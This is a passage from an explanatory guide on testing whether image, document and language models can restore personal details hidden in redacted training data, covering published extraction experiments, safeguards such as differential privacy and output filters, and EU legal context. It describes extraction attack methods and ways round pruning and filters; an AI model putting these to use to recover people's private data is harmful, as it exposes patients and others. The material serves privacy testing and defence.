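Luo and colleagues also found some direct evidence that models can restore text from their original training. They knew what data their small models had trained on before the Enron fine-tuning, and the largest model could sometimes restore masked passages from it. One passage was a list of biographical categories for a Brazilian sprinter at the 1948 Olympics. However, much of that list is predictable, and the researchers selected the passages because the model could restore them, so these examples don't show how often the model succeeds overall.

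The limit matters less to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because Wang and Asokan tested a similar case. If the hospital chose a diffusion model for its 40,000 letters, it could mask only the phone numbers and have the model fill in one token per step. It could then repeat the test with held-out letters, and with the model from before fine-tuning. This would add the held-out comparison that the published targeted results lack.

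Using the correct number of masks for each phone number tests the worst case. If the black bar doesn't reveal the number's length, the hospital should also try several other mask counts on both the training and held-out letters.

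## Testing models that read document images

Some multimodal models, which take both images and text as input, answer questions about a picture of a page. A hospital might train one to read phone numbers and dates from scanned intake forms. To test what such a model memorized, a tester erases a field from a training form, asks the original question about that field, and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

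The model answers in text instead of repainting the erased area, so scoring is as simple as it is for a redacted letter. It is harder to make sure that the rest of the page doesn't reveal the answer.

### The erased-answer experiment

Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) published the clearest version of this test in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*. They used DocVQA, a public visual question answering (VQA) dataset with about 40,000 training examples based on scanned letters, reports, tickets and similar documents. Every answer is printed on its page, so a tester can find and erase it.

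If I is the page, Q the question, a the correct answer and f the model, the answer is extractable when

f(I with a erased, Q) = a

The researchers took these steps:

1. Choose about 5,400 training questions at random, covering about 1,200 pages.
2. Use text-recognition software to find every occurrence of the answer on the page, and cover each with a blank white box.
3. Check the results by hand, and discard questions whose answer is still visible or easy to work out. This left 4,654.
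4. Ask the tested model the original question about the erased page.
5. Ask a control model that trained without these examples the same question.
6. Count the answer as memorized if only the tested model gets it right.

The models tested were Donut (176 million parameters), two sizes of Pix2Struct (282 million and 1.3 billion) and PaLI-3 (5 billion). Training stopped early for each model to avoid overfitting, so the results don't come from deliberately overtrained models.

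Donut, trained at its highest image resolution, gave 63 memorized answers, or 1.4% of the questions tested. Pix2Struct gave about 94, or 2%. These answers included names, travel destinations and ticket numbers that occurred only once in the training data. PaLI-3 reproduced no personal details at its highest resolution.

Reducing Donut's training resolution in three steps raised the number of memorized answers from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756, or 16% of those tested. According to the researchers, a model that can't read the small print can reduce its training error only by memorizing the answers. A hospital that shrinks its scans to save computing time may therefore increase leakage.

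### Memory or chance

The control models answered some questions correctly without having trained on them. For Donut and Pix2Struct, these correct answers were mostly common ones, such as page numbers and the names of organizations that appear throughout the collection. PaLI-3's control could also answer from general knowledge, for example by working out an acronym from the topic of the page.

To allow for variation between training runs, Pinto and colleagues also trained models on 50 random selections of the data, arranged so that each tested example was in exactly 25 of them. For each example, they calculated

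memorization score = success rate of the 25 models trained with it − success rate of the 25 trained without it

If 15 of the first 25 models give the erased answer and none of the other 25 do, the score is 0.6. If all 50 give it, the score is 0, because the answer is easy to guess.

The answers that the simpler test counted as memorized had scores from 0 to 1. For most of them, models trained without the example almost never gave the answer, so the simpler test mostly identified real memorization. However, only some training runs may produce a model that repeats a memorized answer.

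A tester with only one control model should also count the answers that only the control gets right. This count gives a rough estimate of how often the two models differ by chance.

### What the attacker needs to know

Pinto and colleagues also tested attackers who know less about the page or the question. The table gives the number of memorized answers:

| What the model receives | Donut | Pix2Struct |
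|---|---|---|
| The page without the answer, and the original question | 63 | About 94 |
| The page without any text, and the original question | 26 | 27 |
| An unrelated page, and the original question | 4 | 21 |
| The page without the answer, and an unrelated question | 0 | 0 |

Rewording the question reduced the number of memorized answers, but both models still gave some personal details that occurred only once in training. Slightly rotating or shifting the page reduced the number less, and changing the brightness reduced it least. An attacker therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the scan, but knowing the exact question helps a lot.

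If a hospital uses the same question for every form, such as "What is the patient's phone number?", the question is easy to guess. But that question doesn't identify a particular patient, so the model has to recognize the form from what remains on it. The DocVQA results may not apply here, so the hospital should test its own fixed question.

The test also checks only answers that the model learned to give, and a form may contain details that the training questions didn't cover. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) added random private content, unrelated to the task, to training images and found that it changed how the models trained. This suggests that such details can leave a trace in a model, but it doesn't show that the model can restore them.

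### How a page gives the answer away

Pinto and colleagues discarded about 750 of their 5,400 questions, or 14%, because the erasure had failed or the answer was easy to infer. That is about 12 times the number of answers Donut had memorized at high resolution. A control model reduces the error from flawed questions because it would also get many of them right, but it may not read a faint or half-covered number as well as the tested model does.

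Text-recognition errors are a major cause of poor erasure. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested 14 automatic redaction setups on 500 pages of business documents. Even the best setups failed to properly cover at least one important identifier, such as a name or case number, on 96.8% of the pages that had any.

This figure probably overstates how much text stayed visible, because the scoring required a box of the right type that closely matched the hand-drawn one. A box that covered a whole name plus 40% extra area would count as a failure. Text-recognition error rates are more useful to a tester. Tesseract, the program that Pinto and colleagues relied on, failed to recover 17.9% of the important identifiers, and Amazon's Textract missed 14.6%. A tester who searches only the recognized text for a phone number will miss any copy that the program misread.

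The same value can also appear twice in different formats. A date of birth may be "3 May 1966" at the top of a form and "03/05/66" beside the signature, and a search for one won't find the other. The tester should search for every likely format and then have someone who knows the value look for it on the erased page.

The remaining text and layout can reveal an erased answer even when no copy of it remains. If an invoice lists charges of £120 and £80, a model can work out that the erased total is £200. A missing number in a sequence is just as easy to fill in. Pinto and colleagues describe another study in which models inferred a company's name and email address from the look of its invoices, including invoices they had never seen. A model could infer a clinic's phone number from its letterhead in the same way. Covering the whole field, not just the answer, hides the answer's length.

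Models often give confident answers when asked about erased fields, and these answers aren't evidence of memory. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports that models may invent a value for a covered field instead of declining to answer. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem that uses degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns that models may rely on familiar language patterns when a historical page is hard to read, even if they do well on clean modern pages.

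When Pinto and colleagues' models failed, they typically gave text from another part of the page. On an intake form, a model might give the emergency contact's phone number instead of the patient's. If the two share a landline, the answer will be correct even though the model read the wrong field.

To check a suspicious success, the tester can print a different phone number in the erased field, as in the replacement test for canaries. Even if the model reads out the new number, it may still have memorized the old one.

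### Newer multimodal models

More recent work shows that document models can reveal personal details from their training data even when given no readable document. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Evidence*, fine-tuned three open models for 15 epochs on sets of 5,000 identity documents. They then asked the models to extract the usual fields from images with no readable document. They counted an output as a leak if at least two of three fields (given name, family name and document number) matched the same training document.

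The table gives the share of outputs with exact matches. DocXPand-25k contains identity cards and passports, and IDNet contains driver's licenses:

| Model | DocXPand-25k | IDNet | IDNet with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 34.6% |
| xGen-Phi3 | 21.5% | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Idefics2 | 18.9% | 0.1% | 30.0% |

Adding noise to a small number of the IDNet training images greatly increased leakage from all three models. This fits the earlier finding about resolution, since both changes make the training pages harder to read.

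These percentages don't show how many people were exposed, because the models often repeated the same identities. When the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 1,000 unrelated photographs, 95.5% of the outputs were leaks, but they exposed only 32 different people. With 1,000 face pictures cropped from identity documents, the rate fell to 82.5% but the number of people rose to 55. A tester should report both the leak rate and the number of different people exposed.

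The measured leak rate also depends on how closely fields must match. On IDNet without noise, LLaVA-1.5's leak rate was 91.0% when fields had to be only 80% similar and 0.4% when they had to match exactly. Common names can also match by chance. In a stricter test on DocXPand-25k, Xu and colleagues required both the given name and the document number to match exactly. LLaVA-1.5 still leaked in 64.2% of outputs, covering 62 different pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

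Pinto and colleagues, by contrast, recovered nothing when they replaced the page with a plain black, white or gray image. The 15 epochs of fine-tuning on a small set of near-identical layouts may explain the difference. The two tests also measure different risks. Xu and colleagues' main test counts a match with anyone in the training data, while someone trying to restore a redacted form wants one particular patient's details.

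A model can also recall some of what it learned from images when prompted with text, and vice versa. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to name them from either pictures or written descriptions. The models could then name some of the people from the other kind of input, though less accurately. Models that learned from pictures and were tested with text did better than the reverse. Larger models were more accurate with both kinds of input, but the share of knowledge that carried over stayed about the same. A hospital that trained a model on scanned forms should therefore also test it with plain-text questions about patients.

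The 2024 experiment still gives the best evidence about redacted copies of particular pages, because the newer studies cover different questions. But its models are small and old by current standards, so its 1–2% recovery rates are a poor guide to how much a current model would restore.

### The déjà vu test for image encoders

An image encoder can't answer questions. It turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use to sort or search images. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test what such a model has memorized about the missing part of a picture. SSL stands for self-supervised learning, which needs no labels.

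They divided ImageNet into three sets, A, B and X, and trained one encoder on A and a control encoder on B. The test then works like this:

1. Take a picture from A and cut out a piece of background that doesn't include the main object, such as a patch of water beside a black swan.
2. Use the encoder trained on A to find the pictures in X whose embeddings are closest to that of the background.
3. Take a vote among the labels of those pictures. If most of them are black swans, the answer is "black swan".
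4. Repeat with the control encoder, and compare the two accuracies.

Both encoders can learn that water often appears with water birds, but only the first trained on this picture. With the VICReg encoder, accuracy was nearly 95% on the 1% of training pictures where the vote was most decisive. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time.

To estimate how much of its training set VICReg had memorized, Meehan and colleagues counted the pictures that only one encoder got right. After 1,000 epochs, the tested encoder was right and the control wrong on more than 15% of the pictures, and the reverse was true for less than 5%. They concluded that VICReg had memorized at least 10% of the set.

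Memorization increased with longer training but hardly changed as the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures. Comparing accuracy on training and test pictures, an ordinary check for overfitting, did not reveal the increase. The encoder could also retain finer details than the labels recorded. For some badger pictures, the closest matches showed the correct species, European or American, although ImageNet puts both in one category.

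### From captions to objects

In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to CLIP, which gives pictures and captions comparable embeddings. They took a training caption, found the public pictures closest to it, and checked whether those pictures contained the same objects as the caption's original picture. A caption such as "a table set for dinner" doesn't mention every object on the table, so matches on the unmentioned objects have to come from general patterns or memory.

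For each caption, they measured precision, the share of the objects found that were really in the training picture. They then calculated

precision gap = share of captions where the tested model is more precise − share where the control is

Without memorization, the gap should be about zero. It was 9.1 percentage points for models trained on 10 million image-caption pairs. The gap for recall, the share of the original objects found, was 9.2 points. Both gaps shrank as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs.

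A tiny advantage on a caption counts as much as a large one, so a gap of 9.1 points doesn't mean that the model memorized 9.1% of the pictures. Memorization was also uneven. For the ten most affected captions, precision and recall could exceed the control's by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments required a second model trained on separate data. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replaced it with something that takes less compute, such as a small classifier that learns to guess the object from the background. This let them test models that other developers had released. The released image encoders memorized less than versions trained on part of the same data, possibly because more data helps a model generalize.

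The controls that need less compute gave similar results on average, but different controls agreed only about 40% of the time on which objects could be guessed from a picture's background. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for showing that a model memorized a particular picture.

The score may also reflect some ordinary learning. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) found that masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, scored unusually high on the déjà vu test but low on another measure of memorization. The paper suggests that this training creates strong links between backgrounds and objects, which can raise the déjà vu score. *Captured by Captions* (2025) adds that counting objects misses other things a model may memorize, such as how the objects are arranged.

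A hospital could use the déjà vu test on an encoder that sorts scanned forms. The hospital would hide the diagnosis on a training form, find the closest forms in a separate collection and check whether they share that diagnosis more often than a control encoder's matches do. The test can't recover a phone number, because the closest forms belong to other patients.

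## Retesting after safeguards are added

If a test shows that a model restores withheld content from memory, the developer can add a safeguard and test again. The second test should use the same items, masks, prompts, decoding settings and number of tries, so that only the safeguard can explain a change in the results. It must also include the held-out items, because some safeguards make a model worse at guessing in general.

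In this invented example, a hospital tests 1,000 phone numbers from its training letters and 1,000 from held-out letters:

| | Restored from training letters | Restored from held-out letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| After the safeguard | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The recovery rate fell by 2.2 percentage points for training letters and by 1.8 points for held-out letters. Most of the drop for training letters therefore reflects worse guessing, and only about 0.4 points could come from reduced memorization.

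When a safeguard requires retraining, the tested items have to stay in the training data, or the test will measure the effect of removing them. Two models trained separately also memorize somewhat different items by chance, so the developer should ideally retrain once without the safeguard for comparison.

A safeguard may also block only the prompts in the original test. After rerunning that test unchanged, the tester should try other prompts and masks and report those results separately.

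### Deduplication

Models are most likely to memorize repeated items, so removing the extra copies should lower the recovery rate for the duplicated group in the sampling plan. It should have little effect on the rate for outliers, which have no extra copies to remove.

Nasr and colleagues tested deduplication on CIFAR-10. They used software to find near-duplicates, removed 5,275 of the 50,000 images and retrained the model. In about a million samples, the number of different training images copied fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They report only one comparison, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of the drop. They expect deduplication to help more with large web collections, where they found a stronger link between duplication and copying.

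Whole-document deduplication can miss repeats of the detail being redacted. If a patient's phone number appears in five letters about different illnesses, the letters aren't near-duplicates and the software will keep them all. The hospital can find the extra occurrences using its own count of how often each number appears, and redact them.

Developers can also change the training method to reduce copying. In *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026) added extra random variables to the diffusion process, similar to the velocity and acceleration of a moving object. On small grayscale images, this delayed and reduced memorization while image quality stayed about the same. The method doesn't guarantee protection for any particular image, and it may not work as well on large models.

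### Redacting before training

If redaction removes every copy of a phone number before training, recovery should fall to the rate for held-out numbers. But redaction software misses some details.

Furukawa and Oprea measured this for Presidio on their medical and legal conversations, with almost identical results for the two sets. The table counts a detail as covered even if Presidio gave it the wrong label:

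| Detail | Share of real details covered | Share of masks that covered a real detail |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |

By this count, Presidio missed 38% of locations. The earlier figure of nearly half seems to include locations that Presidio masked with the wrong label. The figure for dates is low because Presidio often labeled other numbers, such as medication quantities, as dates.

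Even a small miss rate leaves many details in a large dataset. If each of the hospital's 40,000 letters contains one phone number, missing 1% of them leaves 400 in the training data. Repetition makes this worse, because the model can learn a detail from a single missed copy. If a patient's city appears three times and the software has an independent 38% chance of missing it each time, there is a 76% chance that at least one copy remains.

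A random sample of 1,000 letters would include only about ten of the missed phone numbers, too few to give a useful recovery rate. The hospital should search the redacted files for the original numbers and test the ones it finds as a separate group. It should then redact those numbers and retrain the model.

Redaction also made the models less useful. General measures of text quality changed little. For example, perplexity on the medical data rose from 2.37 to 2.47, where lower is better. The decline was larger on tasks that legitimately required personal details, such as editing an email that included the user's name. The models trained on redacted text sometimes wrote placeholders such as "PERSON" where the details belonged. They avoided placeholders in only 64.3% of medical cases and 84.8% of legal ones, while the ordinary models always avoided them.

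Furukawa and Oprea evaluate how accurate redaction is and how much it reduces usefulness, but not how many details an attacker could still recover. The hospital would have to measure that itself.

### Removing memorized images after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove memorized images from a trained model. One approach, pruning, sets selected weights to zero, on the assumption that a small group of weights is responsible for each memorized image.

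In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, on images that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorized. They first prompted the pruned models with the original captions, then tried other inputs. They counted an image as still memorized if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD similarity score above 0.7. Before pruning, the original captions reproduced 98% of the images in version 1.4 and all of those in version 2.0.

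| Model | Pruning method | Still reproduced with original captions | Still reproduced with other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

Pruning with Wanda had mostly broken the link between the caption and the image, so a tester who used only the original captions would have wrongly concluded that it removed every image. When the researchers applied the same procedure to images the model hadn't memorized, it reproduced at most 2% of them, so the other inputs weren't simply forcing the model to draw whatever the researchers wanted.

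The assumption about a small group of weights also seems wrong. Different inputs that led to the same image produced different activity inside the model, and the two pruning methods looked for the responsible weights in different layers. Pruning 10% of the weights in Wanda's target layers instead of 1% did remove the images, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to generate others.

Unlearning methods retrain a model to forget something. Two methods designed to remove whole subjects, such as cars, left 97% and 98% of the memorized images recoverable, while SISS, which is designed to remove individual images, left 39% recoverable.

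Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning the whole model instead. They repeatedly search for inputs that still reproduce a memorized image, then train the model to generate images with similar content but different details from those inputs. They mix in ordinary training images to preserve quality. After five passes, only 2% of the images were still recoverable from version 1.4 and 6% from version 2.0, and image quality didn't decline. The same approach failed when they trained only small adapters.

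This remedy works only on images that the developer already knows the model has memorized. The researchers also tested it with the same kind of input used in the fine-tuning, so another kind might still recover the images. In a redaction test, the visible pixels are a strong cue. The hospital should therefore repeat its masking test after any removal and also try captions.

### Further training

Developers often train a model on private text and then on general examples of following instructions. The second stage might overwrite some of what the model memorized in the first, although that isn't its purpose.

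Wang and Asokan took the LLaDA model they had fine-tuned on Enron emails, trained it further on Tulu 3, and repeated the extraction tests on the same emails. Recovery of email addresses fell in all four layouts they compared, but recovery of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly in three of them.

They suggest that instruction tuning partly overwrites email addresses because these resemble ordinary language, while arbitrary strings of digits survive because they have little to do with the new training. This is plausible but untested. A moderate drop in phone number recovery would also be hard to detect, because recovery before the extra training was only 1.4–4.6%, with standard deviations of up to 2.7 percentage points.

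Starting from a model that already follows instructions doesn't prevent memorization either. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on their medical data. When the prompt contained only a person's name, fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses among the top 25 candidates by 7.5 points for the ordinary version and 8.3 points for the instruction-tuned one.

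A hospital should therefore test the final model after all its training stages. If it also plans to release an earlier version, it has to test that separately.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can affect the trained model. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data without one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results S,

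P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S | D′) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. The limit applies to anything an attacker does with the model, including restoring a redacted number. Suppose a patient has only one letter in the data, and an attacker has a 0.01% chance of guessing the patient's phone number from a model trained without it. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, training on the letter can raise that chance to at most 0.01% × e², or about 0.07%.

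The guarantee doesn't stop the model from learning general patterns or facts found in other records, so details that were easy to guess remain easy to guess.

*Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) describes DP-SGD, the usual training method. At each step, the program calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined change to help hide whether any one example was in the training data.

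In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tried differentially private training on their CIFAR-10 models, but training consistently failed, even with ε at around 50. That setting would have guaranteed almost no privacy anyway, since it lets one training example change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Training also failed when they only limited each example's effect on the model or only added noise.

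Private training of image models has since become practical, mainly because developers no longer start from scratch. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) and *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) both describe the dominant approach as training a diffusion model on public images, then fine-tuning it privately on the sensitive ones. Developers can also limit private training to a small part of the model. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that privately training small adapters balances privacy and quality better than privately training all the weights.

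This approach protects only the data used in the private stage, not images that the original model had already memorized. It would suit a hospital whose X-rays were never public.

Google trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same data mixture as Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no exact copies and no copies within 10% of the original, while every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorized some text.

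Private training substantially reduces a model's usefulness. The report describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that private training is less stable and needs much larger batches and more computation.

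### What the guarantee counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each 1,024-token sequence separately, and repeated sequences count as different records, so protection weakens as text repeats. For k copies, the factor e^ε in the guarantee's limit becomes e^(kε). With ε at 2, this factor is about 7 for one copy and about 22,000 for five. The developers' sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the web data may have contained more copies.

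Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested this gap. They took 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, excluded repetitive text, and gave each model the first 50 tokens. The table shows how often one try produced the rest:

| Model | Exact copy | Exact or within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
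| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |

With five tries, VaultGemma's rate of exact copies rose to 9.8%. These results are consistent with both the guarantee and Google's test, which sampled the training data broadly and so included few heavily repeated passages. But they show that Google's finding of "no memorization detected" depended on which passages it tested.

The comparison with the other models is rough because they differ in size or training method. Diwan and colleagues also couldn't confirm which passages VaultGemma had trained on, and they tested no held-out passages. Still, some successes are hard to explain as guesses, such as VaultGemma completing the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random.

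A hospital that trains privately should treat all of a patient's letters as one protected record. Otherwise, a patient with five letters gets much weaker protection than one with a single letter. Numbers that several patients share, such as a family landline, need a separate check.

### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind compares the answer with the training data and blocks it if a long enough passage matches. This should reduce the recovery rate through the chat window, but it leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

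Exact matching misses copies with small changes. In the test by Diwan and colleagues, 12.7% of VaultGemma's answers were exact or near copies, but only 7.6% were exact. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would have let through about 40% of those copies. The problem may be growing, because near copies make up an increasing share of what Google's models reproduce. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) puts the ratio of approximate to exact memorization at 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5, and reports that the trend continued with Gemini 2.5, although overall memorization rates fell over the same period.

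A filter for long passages will never catch a short identifier such as a phone number. If the developer shortens the required match to a few tokens, the filter will also block ordinary phrases that occur in the training data.

The hospital could instead filter for a list of its patients' phone numbers. The filter would have to recognize each number in different formats, such as 0113 496 0173, +44 113 496 0173, or the digits written out in words. It would also need an exception for patients who ask the chatbot to include their own number in an email. If the chatbot visibly refuses to repeat only the numbers on the list, someone who guesses a number can tell from the refusal that it is on the list.

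The tester should run the same items with the filter on and off. The filtered rate applies to users of the chatbot, while the unfiltered rate applies to anyone who obtains the weights. The tester should also count nearly correct answers given with the filter on, since an attacker may be able to correct a wrong digit.

### Comparison of safeguards

| Safeguard | Expected effect | Observed effect | Remaining gap |
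|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Fewer copies of repeated items | Copied CIFAR-10 images fell from 1,280 to 986 | Outliers, and details repeated in otherwise different documents |
| Redaction before training | Recovery falls to the held-out rate | Presidio covered 99% of phone numbers but only 62% of locations | Missed details, and placeholders in the model's answers |
| Pruning | The model can no longer produce the memorized images | Original captions reproduced 0–20% of images, but other inputs reproduced 53–100% | Most of the images remain in the model |
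| Whole-model fine-tuning against copying | The model forgets the chosen images | 2–6% of images remained recoverable | Images the developer hasn't identified, and untested kinds of input |
| Instruction tuning | Some memorized text may be overwritten | Email recovery fell, but phone recovery barely changed | Phone numbers, and earlier versions of the model |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the effect of each record | Google detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but a test of repeated passages found 7.6% exact copies | Repeated text, data outside the private stage, and lower usefulness |
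| Exact-match output filter | Fewer copies reach users | On repeated passages, about 40% of VaultGemma's copies were inexact and would have passed | Near copies, short identifiers, and anyone with the weights |

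## What to report and who asks for it

A recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to, how the tester selected the items, what the mask covered, how many queries the tester made and which answers counted as correct. For each kind of item, the report should also give the control results, how far the recovery rate exceeded them and the margin of error on that difference. It should list what the tester didn't try, because readers may otherwise assume that the test covered it.

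### A one-page report

This report is invented. It describes a test of the hospital's chatbot, and all its figures are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | The hospital fine-tuned the model on 40,000 complete discharge letters. The attacker holds a redacted letter, can use the chatbot and wants the patient's phone number. |
| Items | One letter per patient, drawn at random within each of four groups. Staff set aside the held-out patients before training. |
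| Mask | A marker of fixed width replaces the whole phone field. Staff also searched for other copies of the number and removed them. |
| Queries | 100 per letter, each in a new conversation, with one fixed prompt and the deployed settings. Web search and file retrieval were off. |
| Scoring | A letter counts as restored if at least one answer has every digit right, ignoring spaces. An answer that lists several numbers counts as wrong. |
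| Controls | The same procedure on held-out letters, and on the model before fine-tuning. |
| Not tried | Other prompts, adding the patient's name, more than 100 tries, and access to probabilities or weights. |

| Group | Letters tested, training and held-out | Restored, training | Restored, held-out | Excess, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in five or more letters | 200 each | 36 | 4 | 16.0 ± 5.7 points |
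| Unusual letters | 200 each | 6 | 2 | 2.0 ± 2.7 points |
| Psychiatric and HIV clinics | 200 each | 10 | 1 | 4.5 ± 3.2 points |
| Random letters | 1,000 each | 14 | 11 | 0.3 ± 1.0 points |

Before fine-tuning, the model restored 9 numbers from the training letters and 9 from the held-out ones, so there is no sign that the training letters were easier.

The results are strong evidence of memorization for repeated numbers and good evidence for the two sensitive clinics, but they are inconclusive for unusual letters. The random group shows no clear excess, but the upper end of its range is 1.3 points, or about 520 of the 40,000 letters.

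The hospital could use the same data to make much more reassuring claims. Over all the training letters tested, the model restored 66 of 1,600 numbers, or 4.1%, which hides the 18% rate for repeated numbers. Averaging over answers would look even better. If the right number appeared in 410 of the 160,000 answers about training letters, the hospital could truthfully write that 99.7% of answers didn't reveal the number, even though an attacker needs only one that does.

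Reporting only the successes would overstate how much the model memorized. A headline about 66 leaked phone numbers would leave out the 18 that the model restored from held-out letters, which it had never seen. A few striking transcripts would be even less informative, because readers couldn't tell a lucky guess from a memorized number.

### What developers publish

Developers' model reports give much less detail than this. Google's VaultGemma report does give the prompt length, the matching rule and the approximate number of samples, so readers can interpret its negative result. With no copies in about a million samples, the average rate for samples drawn that way is probably below 3 in a million. But this average is a poor guide to how the model handles heavily repeated passages, some of which Diwan and colleagues later got it to copy. A separate test of repeated text might have revealed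 the problem before release.

VaultGemma's developers also tested only with prefixes, so the result doesn't show what someone with a redacted copy could recover. Google's Gemini 2.5 report usefully distinguishes exact from approximate copies, but it too measures copied passages rather than the recovery of particular hidden details. For a diffusion language model, a prefix test could miss most of the risk, as Wang and Asokan's infilling results showed.

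Less information is available for image models. Kim and No wrote in May 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization, and that included the models' own developers. The masking tests described in earlier sections all come from research papers, not from developers' release reports.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection law gives developers a reason to test more thoroughly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover a model that counts as anonymous, although it does cover training one on personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how to decide whether a model is anonymous.

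According to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, the Board considers the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic means, and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The law firm William Fry describes the required likelihood as "insignificant", while slides by the EDPB secretariat (2025) use "very unlikely". The Board didn't set a number and wants authorities to assess each case separately.

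The reference to probabilistic extraction matters for test design, because a test with one answer per letter isn't enough to meet it.

Both the slides and Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) list the attacks that a developer should test:

- attribute inference, or working out an unknown detail about a person
- membership inference
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model
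- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, or working backward from the model to its training data
- reconstruction

A redacted-copy test covers reconstruction of the hidden detail, much of attribute inference and some regurgitation. It doesn't cover membership inference, which can succeed on letters that the model can't restore, so a hospital that wants to call its model anonymous needs other tests too. The invented report would already rule out that claim, because the excess for repeated numbers is far from insignificant.

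The opinion guides authorities that apply the EU's rules. It would apply to a hospital in Dublin but doesn't bind the regulator of a hospital in Leeds, because the UK now has its own version of the GDPR.

### What the EU code of practice asks for

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) contains the code's copyright rules.

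An earlier draft called for reasonable efforts to keep a model from memorizing protected content to the point where it repeatedly produced infringing outputs, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The final version dropped this provision, according to the digital rights group Communia (2025). Signatories instead promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way.

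A developer could plausibly meet this commitment with an output filter, even if the weights still hold the content. To judge the filter, a reader needs test results from the deployed system with the filter on, but those results are little help in assessing a model whose weights anyone can download. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* notes that the documentation for open-source models must warn users against infringing uses, though a warning doesn't change what the model can restore.

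According to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025.

### Whether a model holds copies

Copyright matters little for discharge letters, but courts in copyright cases have had to decide a similar factual question, which is whether an output shows that the model contains the original.

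GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, by the European Audiovisual Observatory's count. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

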